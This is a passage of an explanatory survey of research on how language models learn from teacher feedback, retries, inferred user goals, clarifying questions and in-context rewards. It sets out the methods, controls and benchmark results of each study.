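*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same set-up in the same month, with several of the same researchers. In developmental psychology, where the term comes from, social meta-learning is how children learn to learn from other people. The paper compared two ways of training its main student model, Gemma 3 12B.

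In the offline variant, the untrained student holds many dialogues with the teacher, and the researchers keep the successful ones and train the student to imitate its own turns in them. In the online variant, the student keeps generating new dialogues as its weights change. It holds eight dialogues about each problem, and the algorithm scores every dialogue $k$ against the others by its reward $r_k$:

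$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with 0, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training makes the student's turns in the successful dialogues more probable and those in the failed ones less probable. The actual rewards also shrink with each turn, so quick success counts for more. Offline training uses only successful dialogues from an earlier version of the student, while online training uses both successes and failures from the current version. Online training did clearly better on new problems. Students trained online on dialogues of at most four turns kept improving for up to ten turns at test time.

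Multi-turn training also generates more text per problem than single-turn training, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Cook and colleagues gave a single-turn student four times as many attempts per problem during training. It did about as well as the multi-turn student on the first turn but fell further behind as the conversation continued. Training on mathematics also improved the use of feedback on code, and vice versa.

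Another of their tests uses the benchmark Lost-in-Conversation, which splits a problem into pieces and reveals one per turn. This shows more directly whether the student takes in new information, because retries alone should help little when the student can't reliably guess a number it hasn't been told. The untrained student solved 92.0% of the mathematics problems when it saw them whole and 62.7% when they arrived in pieces. Single-turn reinforcement learning raised the score on split problems to 63.7%, offline Social Meta-Learning to 67.1% and the online variant to 69.9%. However, the missing pieces are facts about the problem rather than how-to knowledge, and the trained student still scored 24 points lower than on whole problems.

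A student model could also ask for information it lacks. Social Meta-Learning alone does little to encourage this, and the students learned to do so only slowly. Cook and colleagues therefore added a preparatory stage, Q-priming. They took dialogues between the student and teacher and replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions, more often in early turns than in later ones. To produce these questions, they showed the student the teacher's private information and had it write a question whose answer would help. After training on these examples and then by reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification on Lost-in-Conversation, and it made far fewer premature attempts to answer. It also solved more mathematics problems than a student prepared on dialogues without added questions.

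### How2: storing the answers

In *How^2*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025) studied agents that ask how-to questions and keep the answers. In a test based on the video game Minecraft, an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had to craft items by moving materials into the right squares of a grid. It succeeded in about 20% of the tasks without help, and in 50% to 59% when it could put every question to a teacher with access to a perfect planner.

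The teacher answered in one of four styles, from exact commands to a loose description. Dagan and colleagues stored the answers and let the agent look them up when the same item came up again with different materials in different places. The figures below come from a set of 570 tasks, across which 107 items recur.

| Style of answer, for a glass bottle | Success when asking afresh | Success with plain storage | Success with full How2 |
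|---|---|---|---|
| Exact commands (move one unit from slot I16 to square A1) | 58% | 32% | 50% |
| Commands without slot numbers (move glass to A1) | 53% | 41% | 49% |
| The same, grouped into subgoals (smelt the glass, then craft the bottle) | 56% | 46% | 50% |
| Loose description (arrange the glass in a small V) | 51% | 41% | 53% |

Exact commands worked best when the agent used them immediately and worst when it stored them for later use. Later use changes the surface details but keeps the rule, so it shows how much of the agent's success came from copying. Slot I16 held glass the first time and may hold sand the next, so a command that names the slot may no longer work. The subgoals and the loose description lost only 10 points, because the recipe they give is still correct when the materials move.

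The full version of How2 adds two steps to plain storage. Before saving an answer, a language model rewrites it in general terms, for instance by replacing a slot number with the name of the item. Before using a saved answer, it checks whether the answer fits the current situation, and it asks the teacher again if no saved answer fits. With these steps, the agent had an average success rate of 50% and consulted the teacher in 53% of tasks. When it asked afresh every time, it had a success rate of 54% and consulted the teacher in 92% of tasks. With plain storage, it consulted the teacher in only 26% of tasks, but its success rate fell to 40%.

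Using examples to train a model can cause a related problem. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model score its own actions after reading a complete successful demonstration, then trained it on those scores. The model did worse than it did without this training, because the scores rewarded copying the demonstration even where the copied action was wrong. They propose replacing the demonstration with short comments on what went wrong at each turn.

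Some of the help in How2 was with recognizing impossible tasks rather than learning how to make something. In 100 of the 570 tasks, the item can't be made, and the agent should say so. The agent did this much better when it could ask a live teacher, but lost much of that improvement with plain storage. Dagan and colleagues' explanation is that a live teacher's response, unlike a stored recipe, implies whether the task can be done.

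### Would retries have done as well?

Each round of feedback in RL2F gives the student a hint, but also the news that its last answer was wrong and another attempt. If a student has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each try, independently of the others, its chance of solving it within $n$ tries is

$$P(\text{solved by try } n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

At $p = 0.1$, a student would reach 65% accuracy within ten tries without any hints. Cumulative accuracy also can't fall, because the checker ends the dialogue at the first correct answer, before the student can replace it with a wrong one. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that the student used the feedback.

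In June 2026, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues ran the missing control in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They gave 13 open-weight models up to ten attempts on problems much like those Klissarov and colleagues used. In the retry condition, the model saw its previous attempt and was told to produce a corrected solution. In another condition, it wrote its own feedback. Each model also taught every other model, without access to the reference solution. The figures are the average rise in percentage points from the first attempt to the tenth.

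| Test | Retries only | Own feedback | Best available teacher | Retries as a share of the best teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 51% |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 50% |

So retries alone produced about half the gain that came with the best teacher. The other half probably slightly overstates what feedback adds, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results, which favours lucky runs. With 300 to 512 problems per test, luck might explain a few points but not 10 to 17. On Codeforces, the teachers also had the software test results, which the retrying students did not, so part of the gain there may come from them.

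The ARC-AGI row is less reliable than the others. On its first attempt, before any feedback, Gemma 4 31B solved about 10% of the puzzles in the retry run and 53% in the run with its own feedback, so something other than feedback must have differed between the runs.

Individual students also differed widely from these averages. Llama 1B, a very small model, gained 1 point on Codeforces from retries and 20 with its best teacher. Hints added almost nothing for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model in the study, which gained 14.3 points on Omni-MATH from retries and 15.0 with its best teacher.

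Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the gain depends much more on the student than on the teacher, and that using feedback is a separate ability from solving problems at the first attempt. In one of their examples, Gemma 4 31B starts behind GPT-OSS-120B on Codeforces and finishes ahead. Retries alone gained Gemma 27.1 points and GPT-OSS-120B 9.4, compared with 35.2 and 17.8 with each model's best teacher. The teacher added about 8 points for both models, which weakens the example because Gemma's larger gain came from retrying. Gemma did gain more from the teacher than GPT-OSS-120B on Omni-MATH and Linguini.

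### Which controls settle the matter?

The studies differ in which alternative explanations they can rule out. The most important controls are a run with the same number of attempts but no outside feedback, and a new task on which the student has to apply what it was told.

| Study | Same attempts without outside feedback | Lesson applied to a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | No | No |
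| Zhu and colleagues | Partly (no error messages) | Yes, within the same world |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Partly (the model as its own teacher) | No |
| Cook and colleagues | No | No |
| Dagan and colleagues | Partly (one run with no teacher) | Yes |
| Cupiał and colleagues | Yes | No |

Extra attempts can't explain why students trained with RL2F and Social Meta-Learning did better than students with single-turn training, because both groups got the same number of turns and the same kind of teacher. But these methods may have made students better at retrying. The original Gemini 2.5 Flash often repeated its wrong answer word for word, so a student that had only learned to try something different after each failure would also improve, even if it ignored the hints.

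One of Klissarov and colleagues' results gives this explanation some support. They trained a student to predict the teacher's comments as well as its own answers, then had it act as its own teacher, without access to the solution. It did better than a student with a teacher that had the solution. Since nothing new entered the conversation, the improvement must have come from what was already in the weights, including anything the student had learned in training about spotting mistakes.

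Cook and colleagues have evidence on the other side. After each comment from the teacher, they measured the probability the student assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose steadily for a student trained on successful dialogues but showed no clear trend for one without this training. The measure does not depend on a lucky attempt, but it could still rise a little just because each failure rules out a wrong answer. A run without hints would show how much. A more direct test would give a trained student hints for a different problem, like the explanation of the wrong machine in the cellar example. None of these studies reports such a test, and the models of Cupiał and colleagues had no special training in using feedback.

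A hint can also help by prompting the student to use an ability it already had, without teaching it anything. The model that wrongly assumed a solution shrinks to zero could evidently already solve the equation without that assumption, since it went on to do so. Many hints in competition mathematics probably work this way, pointing to a mistake that the student then fixes with methods from its training.

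Sometimes the teacher clearly supplied something the student lacked. When Cupiał and colleagues showed the teachers the answers to the Linguini puzzles, the share that students solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. The number of attempts was the same, so the difference came from what the teachers knew. What the students learned is less clear. A separate model that checked the hints flagged at most 5% of them as leaks, but a hint can reveal most of the solution without stating the answer. In one ARC-AGI dialogue, the teacher listed the correct rotation for each of the four arms of a cross, so the student only had to draw the result. It did so correctly, which takes some skill, but it never had to apply the rule to a second puzzle.

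How2 does include that second step. With answers from the exact-command teacher, the agent succeeded in 67% of the tasks in which it used one stored answer and asked nothing, although these tasks may have been easier than average. But Minecraft recipes are all over the internet, so the stored answer may have helped the model recall something from its training data. Dagan and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't alter the recipes the way CL-bench's experts altered their material.

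## Can a model work out what someone wants from what they say?

A player who misunderstands how the pump works soon finds out, because the machine stays off or an error message appears. But a player who has misunderstood the goal may get no such signal, since the pump runs just as well when it fills the wrong tank. People also leave so much unsaid that their words usually fit several goals.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects the payment to go out at the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the checking account, emptying it and triggering overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it without achieving everything the person wants. By that definition, almost every everyday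 request is misaligned, since there is nearly always a way to do what was said that the person wouldn't want. The listener has to judge which goals the person is likely to have, among those that fit the words.

### Goal inference as a calculation

Bayes' rule works for goals as it did for levers. If $g$ is a candidate goal and $u$ is what the person said, then

$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

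Here $P(u \mid g)$ is the chance that someone with goal $g$ would have said those words. The denominator is the same for every goal, so the probability of a goal given the words is proportional to its prior, $P(g)$, times $P(u \mid g)$.

Suppose someone in a living room with an open window tells a household robot, "It's cold in here." They may want the heating turned up (which the robot initially gives a probability of 60%), the window closed (30%) or a blanket (10%). People with any of these goals are about equally likely to mention the cold, so the remark barely changes these probabilities. Then the person adds, "The last gas bill was awful."

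| Goal | Prior | Chance of the remark about the bill, given the goal | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating turned up | 60% | 1% | 0.006 | 25% |
| Window closed | 30% | 4% | 0.012 | 50% |
| Blanket | 10% | 6% | 0.006 | 25% |

The best guess is now that the speaker wants the window closed, although nobody has mentioned the window. Someone who wanted the blanket would be slightly more likely to make this remark, but wanting the blanket had a much lower prior. With equal priors, the blanket would have been the best guess, at 55%.

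The percentages in the third column are invented, and a real robot would have trouble finding them because nobody records how often people who want a blanket complain about gas bills. The robot also can't infer a goal outside the three listed, such as wanting only sympathy.

### Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, took both the list of goals and the missing probabilities from language models. Their method, called GOOD, repeats these steps after each exchange with the user:

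1. For each goal on the list, a model gets the instruction to role-play a person who has that goal. The software then reads off how probable the model finds the words the user actually said. "I'd like something sweet" should score higher for a person who wants cocoa than for one who wants noodles.
2. The list includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person with no stated goal. If this entry scores highest, none of the listed goals explains the words well, and a model proposes new ones.
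3. A model removes goals that no longer suit the conversation. The software also drops any goal that has stayed in last place for several rounds.
4. The software scores the revised list and passes the few most probable goals to a planner, which can choose actions that serve several of them. If the "Unspecified Goal" still leads, the planner does nothing.

GOOD therefore represents its uncertainty as an explicit list of goals with a probability for each. Scoring the goals requires the probability a model assigns to any given text, so Ma and colleagues used an open model, Llama 3 8B, for that step and GPT-4o-mini for conversation and planning. They convert the scores directly into probabilities, which in effect gives every listed goal the same prior and would favour the blanket in the cold living room example.

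The tests of GOOD used ten simulated grocery shoppers and five simulated users of a home robot, with one run for each. GOOD did clearly better than a version in which a model named the most likely goal without calculating scores. Its advantage was smaller over a version that kept no list of goals and planned directly from the conversation. A language model acting as judge preferred GOOD's shopping baskets, but human judges saw no significant difference. On the robot tasks, neither the model nor the human judges saw a significant difference. The scores evidently improved the choice among listed goals, but it is much less clear that the list was needed, since a planner that reads the whole conversation can work out the user's wishes from it.

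### Bayesian Teaching

In GOOD, software around the model does the Bayesian calculation. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to make Bayesian updates itself.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with a flight recommendation task that has five rounds. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. A user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users. The user's preferences stay fixed throughout but are never stated, so the assistant has to infer them from the user's choices. After every round, the researchers measured the assistant's accuracy on 100 new sets of flights.

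The models were compared with a Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 simulated users as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule exactly. Human volunteers also played the assistant for 48 of these users. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
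| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most models hardly improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B was an exception and gained more than the human volunteers, but it needed five rounds to reach the accuracy the Bayesian Assistant had after one. Neither asking the stalled models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made much difference.

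Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on recorded five-round conversations. In one version, called oracle teaching, the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, the recordings contained the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, many of which were wrong. Bayesian teaching worked better, with Gemma 2 9B reaching 76% in the final round, compared with 61% after oracle teaching.

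A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the assistant can't know yet, so a model trained on it has to produce something that doesn't follow from the conversation. The Bayesian Assistant's guess, even when wrong, always follows from what the user has shown so far, so a model can learn how to get from the evidence to the guess.

The skill also transferred to tasks outside the training data. On hotel recommendations, the same Gemma model scored 37% before training, 53% after oracle teaching and 66% after Bayesian teaching. On a shopping test with real products, it scored 54%, 61% and 73%.

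When 500 real people took the role of the user, the untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but did not improve from round to round. Qiu and colleagues suggest that real travellers are predictable, so a model can do well by relying on its prior. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a Google Research article on the study, mentions the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that always recommends the cheapest flight will please most people without learning anything about them. Only improvement over rounds shows that a model is inferring what a user wants, and the trained models did improve.

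*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal workings of the trained Gemma models. The Bayesian-taught model matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the oracle-taught model 69%. Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple statistical readers, to extract an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. When they copied the Bayesian-taught model's internal estimates into the oracle-taught model, its recommendations improved but remained worse than the Bayesian-taught model's. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have improved both the model's estimate of what the user wants and its use of that estimate.

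### Tests on current models

The models in the flight study are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may not fail in the same ways. Newer tests use different tasks, and their scores aren't comparable with the flight results.

*JARVIS-Bench* (November 2026) tests 54 models on long records of users' daily lives, including on preferences the users never stated outright. With the benchmark's "lifelong memory" of the user, GPT-6 Astra was right 73.2% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 72.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 70.0%. The smallest models scored about 51%. Preferences about work and study were the easiest to infer, and those that spanned several areas of life were the hardest.

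Results can also depend heavily on how a test is worded. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests models on requests that leave something unspecified. GPT-6 Astra got 66% of the tasks about preferences right with the original prompt and 99% when the prompt contained explicit requirements in JSON, a structured text format. Claude 5 Sonnet's score rose only from 94% to 97%. Astra could evidently solve almost all of these tasks, so its lower score mostly reflects how it interpreted the original prompt.

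A model can also perform a task well without meeting the needs of the person who set it. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the same tasks with different simulated users. For example, one traveller might want a detailed comparison and another a quick recommendation. Each user had a private description that the model never saw, and the graders counted a need only after the user had expressed it. Strong task performance did not guarantee that a model met these needs, and models that met them well in one domain did not always do so in another. In the travel tasks, performance and users' needs can conflict because the original scoring rewards the assistant for recording a choice, while some users want to compare further or put off deciding. Deng and colleagues therefore left travel out of their average for task performance.

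### When is a question worth asking?

The robot in the cold living room doesn't have to rely on inference, because it can ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a formula from decision theory to work out when it should. If $b$ stands for the agent's current probabilities, $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action it could take now. A question $q$ may get various answers $y$, each of which would lead to new probabilities $b_y$. The value of the question is

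$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

and the agent should ask if this is greater than the cost of bothering the user.

Suppose fulfilling the person's wish is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the robot closes the window without asking, the expected value is 0.5. It could first ask, "Shall I close the window?" Half the time the answer is yes, and the robot gets 1. If the answer is no, the heating and the blanket are equally likely, so its best guess has an expected value of 0.5. The average is 0.75, so asking adds 0.25. Asking "Heating, window or blanket?" adds 0.5, because the answer would tell the robot exactly what the person wants. Asking about the person's favourite colour adds nothing, because no answer would change what the robot does.

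The value of a question also grows with the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for correctly identifying an animal and 10 for correctly identifying a patient's illness. The penalty for each question was the same in both tasks, and the agent kept asking questions for longer in the illness task. A rule that stops the agent at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, would not account for the difference in reward.

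The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate the probabilities. Across four kinds of task, the method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 on a mixture of the animal and illness tasks, while the best alternative scored 3.65. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 an agent would score by never asking anything.

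An agent with accurate probabilities should, on average, score at least as well as one that never asks, since it asks only when it expects the gain to exceed the penalty for asking. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

Early chat models rarely asked users what they wanted. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) blamed training that rewards each reply separately, because a question usually helps only in a later turn. They had a language model invent different users, write successful and unsuccessful conversations with them, and then revise the conversations so that users did not volunteer their preferences too early. They used the revised conversations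 to train a much smaller model by reinforcement learning, with the reward at the end of each conversation. In a study with real users, the smaller model did better than a far larger one with careful instructions.

More recent models do ask, but not always well. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on ambiguous questions, with up to five chances to ask for clarification. A model scores 1 for identifying the intended meaning, minus penalties for the text it writes and for unhelpful questions. Normalised regret compares each model with a planning program on the same problem. It is 0 for a model that does as well as the planner and 1 for one that does no better than the best immediate answer.

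| Model | Intended meaning found | Average number of turns | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the intended meaning about equally often, but extra turns and penalties cancelled nearly all the benefit of Scout's questions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half as much from clarification as the planner did. The planner's task is easier because it chooses from a list of useful questions, while the models have to come up with their own. K2-Think V2 scored very low largely because its replies were long. Its penalty per turn was about ten times Scout's, so the score makes its choice of questions look worse than it was.

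The results also depend on how the user answers. With a cooperative simulated user, Qwen 3.5 Flash took 1.1 turns on average and found the right meaning 71% of the time. With a user who sometimes contradicted themselves, it took 2.3 turns and was right 67% of the time.

Sikes and Sreedharan used artificial planning problems to test whether models would ask about hidden goals without being told to. The models saw part of the goal and a plan based on mistaken beliefs about the situation. None asked a question, but the prompt told them to name the person's goals, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave in an ordinary conversation. With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B, which generally did best, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. Models did much better on some types of problem when told to ask questions first. The goals were arbitrary,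 so common sense about what people usually want was little help.

### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

A model that has correctly inferred a preference can still apply it in the wrong context. Someone who enjoys jokes in casual chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office. Researchers call this error over-personalisation. It matters more as assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, because they can then misapply the same preference repeatedly.

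*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, September 2026) investigated where the error arises. The researchers gave models a request and several of the user's preferences, only some of which suited the request. In one condition, the model only labeled each preference "apply" or "suppress". In a second, it wrote the answer directly, under instructions to use the preferences selectively. In a third, it did both in one reply, labels first. In the fourth, it labeled the preferences in a separate call, and the researchers put those labels into the prompt for the answer.

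The table gives results on BenchPreS, one of their test sets. Leakage is a score from 1 to 10 for how much the answer reflects preferences it should have left out.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly, labels only | The same, labels and answer in one reply | Leakage, direct answer | Leakage, labels and answer in one reply | Leakage, labels from a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
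| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Gemma 4 31B recognised 99% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, yet its direct answers reflected them almost completely. It helped to have the model decide which preferences were suitable before answering, and doing this in a separate call helped most. With the separate call, its answers used the suitable preferences about as much as the direct answers did, or more. Extra reasoning did not replace this step, as Gemma still had a leakage score of 9.6 when it answered directly with its thinking mode on.

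To find out why the labels got worse when an answer had to follow, Jang and colleagues measured a decision score, the logarithm of the odds that a model would choose "apply" over "suppress". Merely announcing that an answer would come next raised this score in every model and on every test set. For Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, the average increase was 3.0, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 20. Telling that model to write "Task completed." instead had little effect. The scores still separated suitable from unsuitable preferences about as well as before, but the models had become more likely to apply both kinds. When the researchers subtracted the average increase from the score, the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B labelled correctly on BenchPreS rose from 15% to 71%.

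The remedy worked less well when the model had to infer the preferences from earlier conversation. On a test set of this kind, leakage was between 6.2 and 7.3 when the models answered directly, and between 4.9 and 6.2 when they used labels from a separate call. For the two Ministral models, the separate call was slightly worse than labelling and answering in one reply. The labels were less accurate here. Even when labelling was their only task, the models ruled out only 66% to 75% of the unsuitable preferences, and a separate call passes those mistakes on to the answer.

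## Can a model learn from rewards reported in its prompt?

A player can learn what went wrong from a correction such as "too early, the gauge hadn't settled". A reward is only a number, so the player has to work out from many rewards which actions lead to high ones. In-context reinforcement learning requires a model to do this from the record of actions and rewards in its context.

### Bandits, regret and UCB1

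Suppose both levers in the cellar start a pump, but neither does so reliably. Lever A works on 40% of pulls and lever B on 60%, which the player doesn't know. Each success is worth 1 and each failure 0. This is a bandit with two options. If $\mu_a$ is the average reward of option $a$, $\mu^*$ that of the best option, and $a_t$ the player's choice on pull $t$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

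Each pull of A adds 0.2, so a player who pulls only A for 100 turns ends with a regret of 20.

The player sees only the result of the lever they pull. A greedy player tries each lever once and then always uses the one with the best average so far. If A works on its first pull and B fails, which happens 16% of the time, the greedy player never pulls B again, because one success keeps A's average above zero while B's stays at zero. Players have to weigh exploration, which gives up reward now to try other levers, against exploitation, which uses the best lever so far and risks missing a better one.

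A standard algorithm called UCB1 balances the two. It tries every option once and then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward of } a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $t$ is the number of pulls so far and $n_a$ is how many of them went to option $a$. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the player uses an option and slowly grows while the player ignores it. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", since the sum is an optimistic estimate of what the option pays. The table continues the unlucky start above, supposing that A then fails twice.

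| Turn | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | A | Fails |
| 4 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A | Fails |
| 5 | 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | B | |

On turn 5, UCB1 goes back to B even though A still has the better average. Another standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each option's average, draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest value.

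### The first tests on language models

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave bandits to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main problem, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had 100 turns. The prompt described the problem, gave the history so far and asked for the next button. Five either-or choices produced 32 versions of it:

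- a story about buttons or about online adverts
- a neutral description or a hint to balance exploration and exploitation
- a raw list of past turns or a summary with each button's number of presses and average reward
- a request for one button or for a probability for each
- an answer alone or step-by-step reasoning first

Nearly every combination of model and prompt failed. Most often, the model stopped pressing the best button, which the researchers call a suffix failure. In 5 of 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. The greedy algorithm did the same in 48% of runs and UCB in 2%. When GPT-4 gave probabilities instead of choosing a button, it tended to spread its presses almost evenly to the end rather than use what it had found. Only GPT-4 with the button story, the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning avoided both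 failures.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary was essential, but the evidence is fairly weak. In a longer test with 40 runs of each version, about 3% of runs with the summary (roughly one run) had a suffix failure, compared with 12% (roughly five) with the raw list. The raw list also had the higher median reward. The researchers still have a sound reason for counting suffix failures, because a model that has abandoned the best button can't find out that it was the best, however long the game goes on.

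*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turns classification into a bandit problem with many options. In Banking77, one of its five tasks, the model reads a customer's question to a bank and picks one of 77 categories. It is then told only whether it was right. The prompt lists earlier questions, the model's answers and whether each answer was correct, followed by the new question.

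The models barely learned with all past answers in the prompt, but they did learn once the software left out the wrong answers and made the models' choices more random. In the most stable version, the software included each earlier correct answer with a probability of 10%, so every prompt held a different sample. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on Banking77 from 6.2% to 72.2%. Removing or inverting the right-or-wrong signals left almost no gain, so the improvement did not come just from seeing more bank questions. The models still learned to some extent when meaningless labels replaced the category names, though accuracy was lower unless the prompt began with one correct example per category.

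The software's selection of which results to show the model was important here. It left only correct examples in the context, as in an ordinary few-shot prompt, except that the model had found them by guessing. The failure with wrong answers is only limited evidence against the model, because with 77 categories, "wrong" rules out just one category while "correct" rules out 76. Still, a good learner should not do worse when its mistakes are included alongside its correct answers.

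### Scores for open-ended work

In *Reward Is Enough* (June 2025), Song, Moeini and colleagues at the University of Virginia extended the idea to tasks where the answer is a whole text. The prompt contains the task and all earlier attempts, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. The model makes a new attempt, which goes into the next prompt with its score. In one version, the instructions alternate between asking for an answer different from every earlier attempt and asking for the best answer in light of the highest-scoring attempts. In another, the model chooses between the two each time.

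One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and rated each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. A problem counted as solved if any attempt so far was correct.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| 50 independent attempts | 49% |
| Attempts with the model's own written comments (Self-Refine) | 47% |
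| Scores in the prompt, model decides when to explore | 84% |
| Scores in the prompt, alternating instructions | 90% |

If every problem had a 6% chance of success on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. The actual figure of 49% suggests that the model kept making the same mistakes on the harder half. Seeing its past attempts might therefore help the model even without scores, by steering it towards new answers. To test this, Song and colleagues showed the model its past attempts without scores and asked for a different answer each time. It performed significantly worse than it did with scores.

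They also ran the full method with every score set to zero, so the scores didn't show which attempts were better. This lowered performance too. But on the scale for the Game of 24, zero means that a step can't lead to a solution, so the prompt also gave the model false information. Shuffling the real scores among the attempts would have been a cleaner control.

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) did something close to that in *PARL*. GPT-4o played 100 games of each of three kinds, with all earlier games in its prompt, and then played 100 test games. In a control run, random rewards replaced the true ones in the prompt.

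| Average reward in test games | True rewards | Random rewards | No earlier games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Frozen Lake (crossing a grid with holes) | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxi (collecting and delivering a passenger) | −697 | −808 | −569 |

The clearest evidence of learning comes from Frozen Lake, where the model reached the goal in about two thirds of games with true rewards and never without them. Once it found a route, it repeated it instead of looking for a better one. The blackjack result must include some luck, because even perfect play loses slightly on average in this version of the game. In Taxi, the model never completed the task, and it did worse with its history than without it. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger suggest that the long records, of up to 100 moves per game, added more noise than information.

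The source of the rewards also matters. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 both wrote and scored the solutions, so no new information entered the context. The scores could help only because the model judges partial solutions better than it produces them. In ScienceWorld, a set of 30 simulated science experiments, the rewards came from the environment, and the method did about 20% better than the alternatives. But on a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on solved 80% with scores in the prompt and 83% with its own written comments instead.

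### Greedy choices

*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) examines why models do badly on bandit games. The study used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. In games with 10 buttons and 50 turns, the two larger models tried 6.5 buttons on average and the smallest tried 4. They tried nearly all of these in the first 10 turns. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the buttons. With 20 buttons and reasoning, the larger models tried fewer than half.

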